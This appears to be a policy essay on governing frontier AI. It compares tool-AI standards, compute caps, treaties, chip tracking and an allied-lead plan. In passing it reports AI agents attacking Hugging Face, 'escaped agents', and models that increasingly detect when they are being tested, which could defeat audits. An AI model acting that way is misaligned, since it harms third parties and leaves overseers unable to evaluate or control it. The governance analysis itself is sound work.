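The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has argued since 2023 that the idea of a race with China helps those companies resist regulation and win public support. The tactic predates the current AI boom. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the response that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Tegmark makes a similar charge against the entente strategy in his aside about tobacco and oil companies. Quartz mocked *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

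Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. They claim it wants rules that would hurt its rivals, whereas AI Now accuses companies of using the race to avoid rules. A company could do both by asking for strict controls on Chinese competitors and light regulation at home. Anthropic has instead asked for regulation of its own models as well as export controls, and the Trump administration has often opposed it on both. Rules that cost every company the same would still favour large ones, which can afford them more easily.

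Amodei can also point to sacrifices, including the lost Chinese revenue and the Pentagon contract. Anthropic says that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars. But in January he reported that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it openly disagreed with the administration. Its reputation for principle may attract customers and staff, so outsiders cannot tell the net cost of these decisions.

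The entente strategy also has fewer disinterested supporters than it seems to. The Carnegie paper of December 2024, which urged the United States to secure a democratic advantage, came from a respected research institute. But Eric Schmidt, one of its four authors, used to run Google and invests in AI companies. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. They may have reached their conclusions honestly, and Anthropic may have hired Cuéllar because he already agreed with the company, but their support is weaker evidence than support from people with nothing to gain.

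An interested party can still be right, and outsiders can check several of the claims behind the entente strategy, just as regulators use trials to check whether a drug company's vaccine works. CAISI and Epoch AI have measured the American lead and found it shorter than the one Anthropic hopes for. Independent estimates of chip production largely support the company's view that China is far behind. There is also independent evidence of China's repression of the Uyghurs.

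The companies' interests matter most where nobody else can check their claims. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close a laboratory is to building a self-improving system, or how much safety work it skips to stay ahead. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could check some of these claims if the companies let them publish their findings.

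## What do the critics want instead, and could it work?

Tegmark wants the democracies to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI and leave AGI alone until somebody can show that people can control it. In *The Hopium Wars* he argues that tool AI can deliver almost everything people hope for, including new medicines, safer cars and cleaner energy, and that humanity can wait a couple of decades for the rest. His best example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

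### The tool AI plan

1. Each government sets binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines, aircraft and restaurant food. The rules get stricter as the possible harm grows, so a hammer needs little or no regulation and fentanyl needs a lot.
2. A company that wants to release an AI tool has to show that it meets the standard. Regulators do not have to prove that it is dangerous. For the riskiest tools, the company must put a number on the chance of failure, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do.
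3. AGI fails the test for now, because nobody knows how to control it, so companies may not release it. In fields where an accident could be catastrophic, such as research on viruses that might cause a pandemic, safety rules also cover development, and Tegmark puts AGI in that group.
4. Once the United States and China each have standards, their regulators compare notes and harmonise the rules, which also makes it easier for companies to export. The two countries then press everyone else to follow, so that no company can move to a country with a weak or corrupt government.

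The first three steps need no treaty. Governments started regulating drugs out of self-interest, and Tegmark expects them to regulate AI for the same reason. He thinks the ban on AGI would also encourage research on how to control it, since a company that solved the control problem could sell AGI at a great profit.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for foreign products. If one country approves a bad drug, most of the victims are its own patients, but an AGI that escaped in one country could harm every other. A national standard therefore protects a country's citizens much less from foreign AI than from foreign medicine, so the fourth step matters more than Tegmark suggests.

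### What his readers objected to

Several readers thought the plan assumed what it needed to prove. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control". When one reader asked about arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds, Tegmark answered that he had defined it as controllable, so if a company could not give a quantitative guarantee of control, its system would fail the standards and the regulator would prohibit its release. Most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, but Tegmark's definition would include an agent that worked independently, as long as people could control it. The reader still concluded that "tool AI" was a new name for safe AI, and that the plan amounted to telling people to build AI safely.

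Tegmark's rule is coherent, but its effect depends on how regulators test for control. Another reader thought AlphaFold would pass easily because it works in one narrow field. But nobody knows how much risk to expect from an assistant that manages someone's daily tasks, so regulators would face the same dispute over how dangerous AI is. A third reader asked where o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would fit. He did not see how anyone could offer a confident guarantee for it or its successors, and he doubted Tegmark's promises of prosperity if language models did not qualify as tools.

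His question is harder to answer now. No developer appears to have published such a guarantee, so a strict version of the rule would probably keep today's best agents off the market along with AGI. A looser version would leave regulators to decide how much autonomy is too much, and Tegmark's essay gives no guidance on where to draw that line.

A controllable tool can also help someone build an uncontrollable one. A reader objected that "a benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code." Tegmark answered that sensible standards would presumably ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones, and he asked the reader to suggest some, since many politicians wanted to know. He noted that governments already restrict who may use controllable but dangerous products such as plastic explosives. But the people most likely to use AI to build AGI work at the companies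 that made the AI, and they can use a model long before its release. Standards would therefore have to govern how companies use their own models internally.

The possibility of secret military projects is a problem for the whole plan. One reader thought a pause in AI would be much harder to verify than a limit on nuclear weapons, and proposed reciprocal monitoring. Anyone who agreed to be monitored for a particular danger could read the other participants' reports on it.

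The most detailed objection was about what enforcement would require. A reader who works on the biological risks of AI expected hardware and training methods to keep improving even if every country stopped large training runs and data centre construction tomorrow. Within ten years, he expected, a self-improving AGI would be within reach of small private data centres, then home servers, then ordinary computers. To enforce the ban, governments would have to confiscate personal computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military bases, and he did not believe they would do this, however frightened they were.

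### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and is its executive director, has tried to turn the idea into rules that a regulator could apply. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) judges a system by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, and GPT-4 is general but not strong in the other two. He would regulate systems that are strong in one property lightly and those strong in two more heavily.

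Full AGI is strong in all three. A company would need the government's approval before training such a system, and would have to guarantee before release that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. Everyone involved in making it would share strict liability, which means paying for any harm it did even if nobody had been careless. Executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. Aguirre wants the liability rules first because legislators could clarify them quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law.

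He also proposes a limit on compute that would apply regardless of a system's abilities. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. If a company trained a small model on a large one's answers, the compute used to train the large model would count towards the small one's total, so distillation would not get around the limit.

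Aguirre chose a training limit above what any model had reached by March 2025. The largest training runs had used about 10²⁶ operations by September 2024 (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), and their compute has doubled about every six months (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At that rate, companies would have passed Aguirre's limit around the spring of 2026, and adopting it now could force them to withdraw models they already sell.

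The United States would start alone. The president would ask every company that does business in the country or uses American-made chips to stop training above the limit, and would warn other governments that the pause might end if they did not take similar steps. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modelled on the IAEA, which could lower the limit if training methods improved or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying advanced chips.

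This is a better answer than the one Tegmark gave when a reader asked what America should do if China raced regardless. The United States would have lost only the months it spent waiting, though Aschenbrenner would reply that a few months might be decisive.

Aguirre acknowledges that his limit may not last. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with frontier models, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about a hundredth of that in five years.

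### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, sets out a principle without any such mechanisms. It calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement's website listed 71,390 signatures in July 2026.

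The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names many of the first signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This range of supporters makes the prohibition harder to dismiss as the demand of one party or profession.

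The signatories do not say who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Estimates of the danger run from below 1% to above 90%, so a consensus could be a long way off. The statement's website defines the AI to be prohibited as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a much lower threshold. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

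The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, which seems to count undecided respondents as opponents of the race.

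### Treaties and the employees' letter

Others have worked on enforcement, which the statement leaves out. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of compute, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe the technical controls that a "Compute Pause Button" would need.

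*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would use a compute threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that might be dangerous. Auditors would examine those projects, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause any whose risks were unacceptable. This would let large but harmless projects continue, but it would work only if the auditors recognised the danger in time. That may be getting harder, because the newest models are getting better at telling when someone is testing them.

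The companies' own employees joined in on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

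Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier labs. The signatories warn that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, whereas Amodei does in his similarly titled September essay.

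Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Nearly half the early signatures came from Anthropic, where about 10% of staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

Company leaders had already moved in this direction. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

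The letter's wording attracted signers who would use the tools very differently. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping and hopes for many superintelligences living alongside people. Another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or the replacement of humanity, and that security measures would be useless against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures.

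The signatories also disagree with Tegmark about why the race continues. He thinks each government would stop on its own once it understood the danger, but they think nobody can risk stopping alone. If they are right, countries would need ways to verify what their rivals are doing before any pause, and his national standards would not be enough.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop it | Until when |
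|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI, 2024 (*The Hopium Wars*) | AGI, and any AI tool that fails the safety standard | National regulators | The developer shows that the risk is below a set limit |
| Compute limits, 2025 (Aguirre) | Training above 10²⁷ operations and running above 10²⁰ a second | The US government, later an international agency | Countries agree to raise the limit |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
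| Conditional treaty, 2025 (Scholefield and colleagues) | Large projects that auditors find too dangerous | A network of AI safety institutes | The risk becomes acceptable |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated; the US government would support work on the tools | Not stated |

### How could anyone check?

Most plans for checking compliance rely on chips because a government can count them, unlike ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think inspectors could do the first two with today's technology.

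Countries would gather known chips into declared data centres, where they could be monitored. Inspectors would have physical access, tamper-proof cameras would run continuously, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result, and could cut the power if they still had doubts.

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could watch just a handful of sites. A treaty could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

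A chip can also help prove where it is. In a method Aguirre describes, a station sends the chip a coded message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip cannot be more than about 150 kilometres away. With several stations, an inspector could tell whether a chip sold to Singapore was still there.

Hidden chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in specific data centres. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million or so include 1.1 million that it attributes to China without naming an owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much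 like other buildings.

How much this matters depends on the limit. By Aguirre's rough figures, a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips, too small for satellites to detect, would need more than three years at full speed to reach his limit of 10²⁷ operations. It could perform 10²⁶ in about four months. If better methods cut the compute needed to a hundredth over five years, about 1,000 chips could do in four months what would take 10²⁷ operations today, and satellites would not detect them. The reader who predicted AGI on home computers may have been wrong about the speed, but this arithmetic supports the direction of his argument.

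Inspectors would need to search for hidden chips at the start of an agreement, because after that they would track every new chip and the hidden ones would age. An early agreement would therefore leave fewer hidden chips to find, and its limit could still be high enough for satellites to help enforce it.

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for action on AI risk, so their doubts about hidden chips are more persuasive than their confidence about known ones. They also assess only what is technically possible. China and the United States would each have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that their armed forces might use.

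Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Cloud companies already keep records of who uses which chips, and power meters can reveal a large cluster. But a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies what chips are running has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the chips' owner cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to hide something.

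A counter built into each chip would be more reliable. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that such a mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began now would finish between about 2032 and 2034, and by then chipmaking may no longer depend on so few companies. Aguirre is more optimistic because he thinks today's chips already have the security features needed for a first version.

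These gaps matter more for some proposals than for others. An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off without knowing anything about AI. Pacing is harder to check, because companies would keep working and inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes also checking training data, for example with software that detects AI-written text if the rules limit how much of it a company may use. A full pause would be easier to verify than the gentler slowdown that company leaders prefer, but it would be much harder to get governments to accept it.

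A country needs less technology to enforce limits on its own companies, since it can already demand their records, question their staff and prosecute their executives. The early steps in Tegmark's and Aguirre's plans could therefore begin before anyone has perfected the chips. However, neither government would have strong evidence of what the other was doing in secret.

### An allied lead with negotiated limits

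Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge combines parts of both camps' plans. He proposes four institutions, which governments would build gradually:

- **Domestic regulation.** Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment for approval.
- **An International AI Agency.** Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that each country's rules met a common standard.
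- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. Inspectors would begin with a registry of chips and random audits.
- **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and private companies would run the largest training projects together in secure facilities.

The scheme depends on access to chips. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Countries would therefore have a strong reason to accept inspections in return for chips, at least until they could make good ones themselves.

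Belfield's offer is close to the incentive Amodei proposed, but the condition is different. Amodei wanted other governments to support a strategy for promoting democracy, while Belfield wants them to regulate their AI companies. An autocracy could accept Belfield's terms without endangering its own rule.

Belfield also shares some of Tegmark's caution. A training run would not go ahead unless the company could assure regulators that the risks were low enough. If governments applied that rule strictly to the allied partnership, the partnership could not build AGI until somebody had solved the control problem. But the governments judging the project's safety would also own it, and they would be under pressure to approve it if China were close behind.

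China's place in the plan is uncertain. Belfield leaves "agreements with adversaries" to the partnership's last phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining frontier projects. Chinese leaders would therefore watch their rivals pool the world's best chips and researchers long before anyone offered them terms on the project. Aschenbrenner's timetable has the same problem. Inviting China into the inspection agency from the start could reduce it, and the US–China dialogue, which has set no limits so far, would be an obvious place to make the offer.

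Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did. He concedes that the case for them would be much weaker if companies learned to train frontier models with far less compute or across many scattered sites. Some of what he planned to build on is already gone. Four months after the paper's date, President Trump revoked the American reporting rules that Belfield had hoped to extend. When the US government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it did not require the buyers to accept any safety rules for the models they would train.
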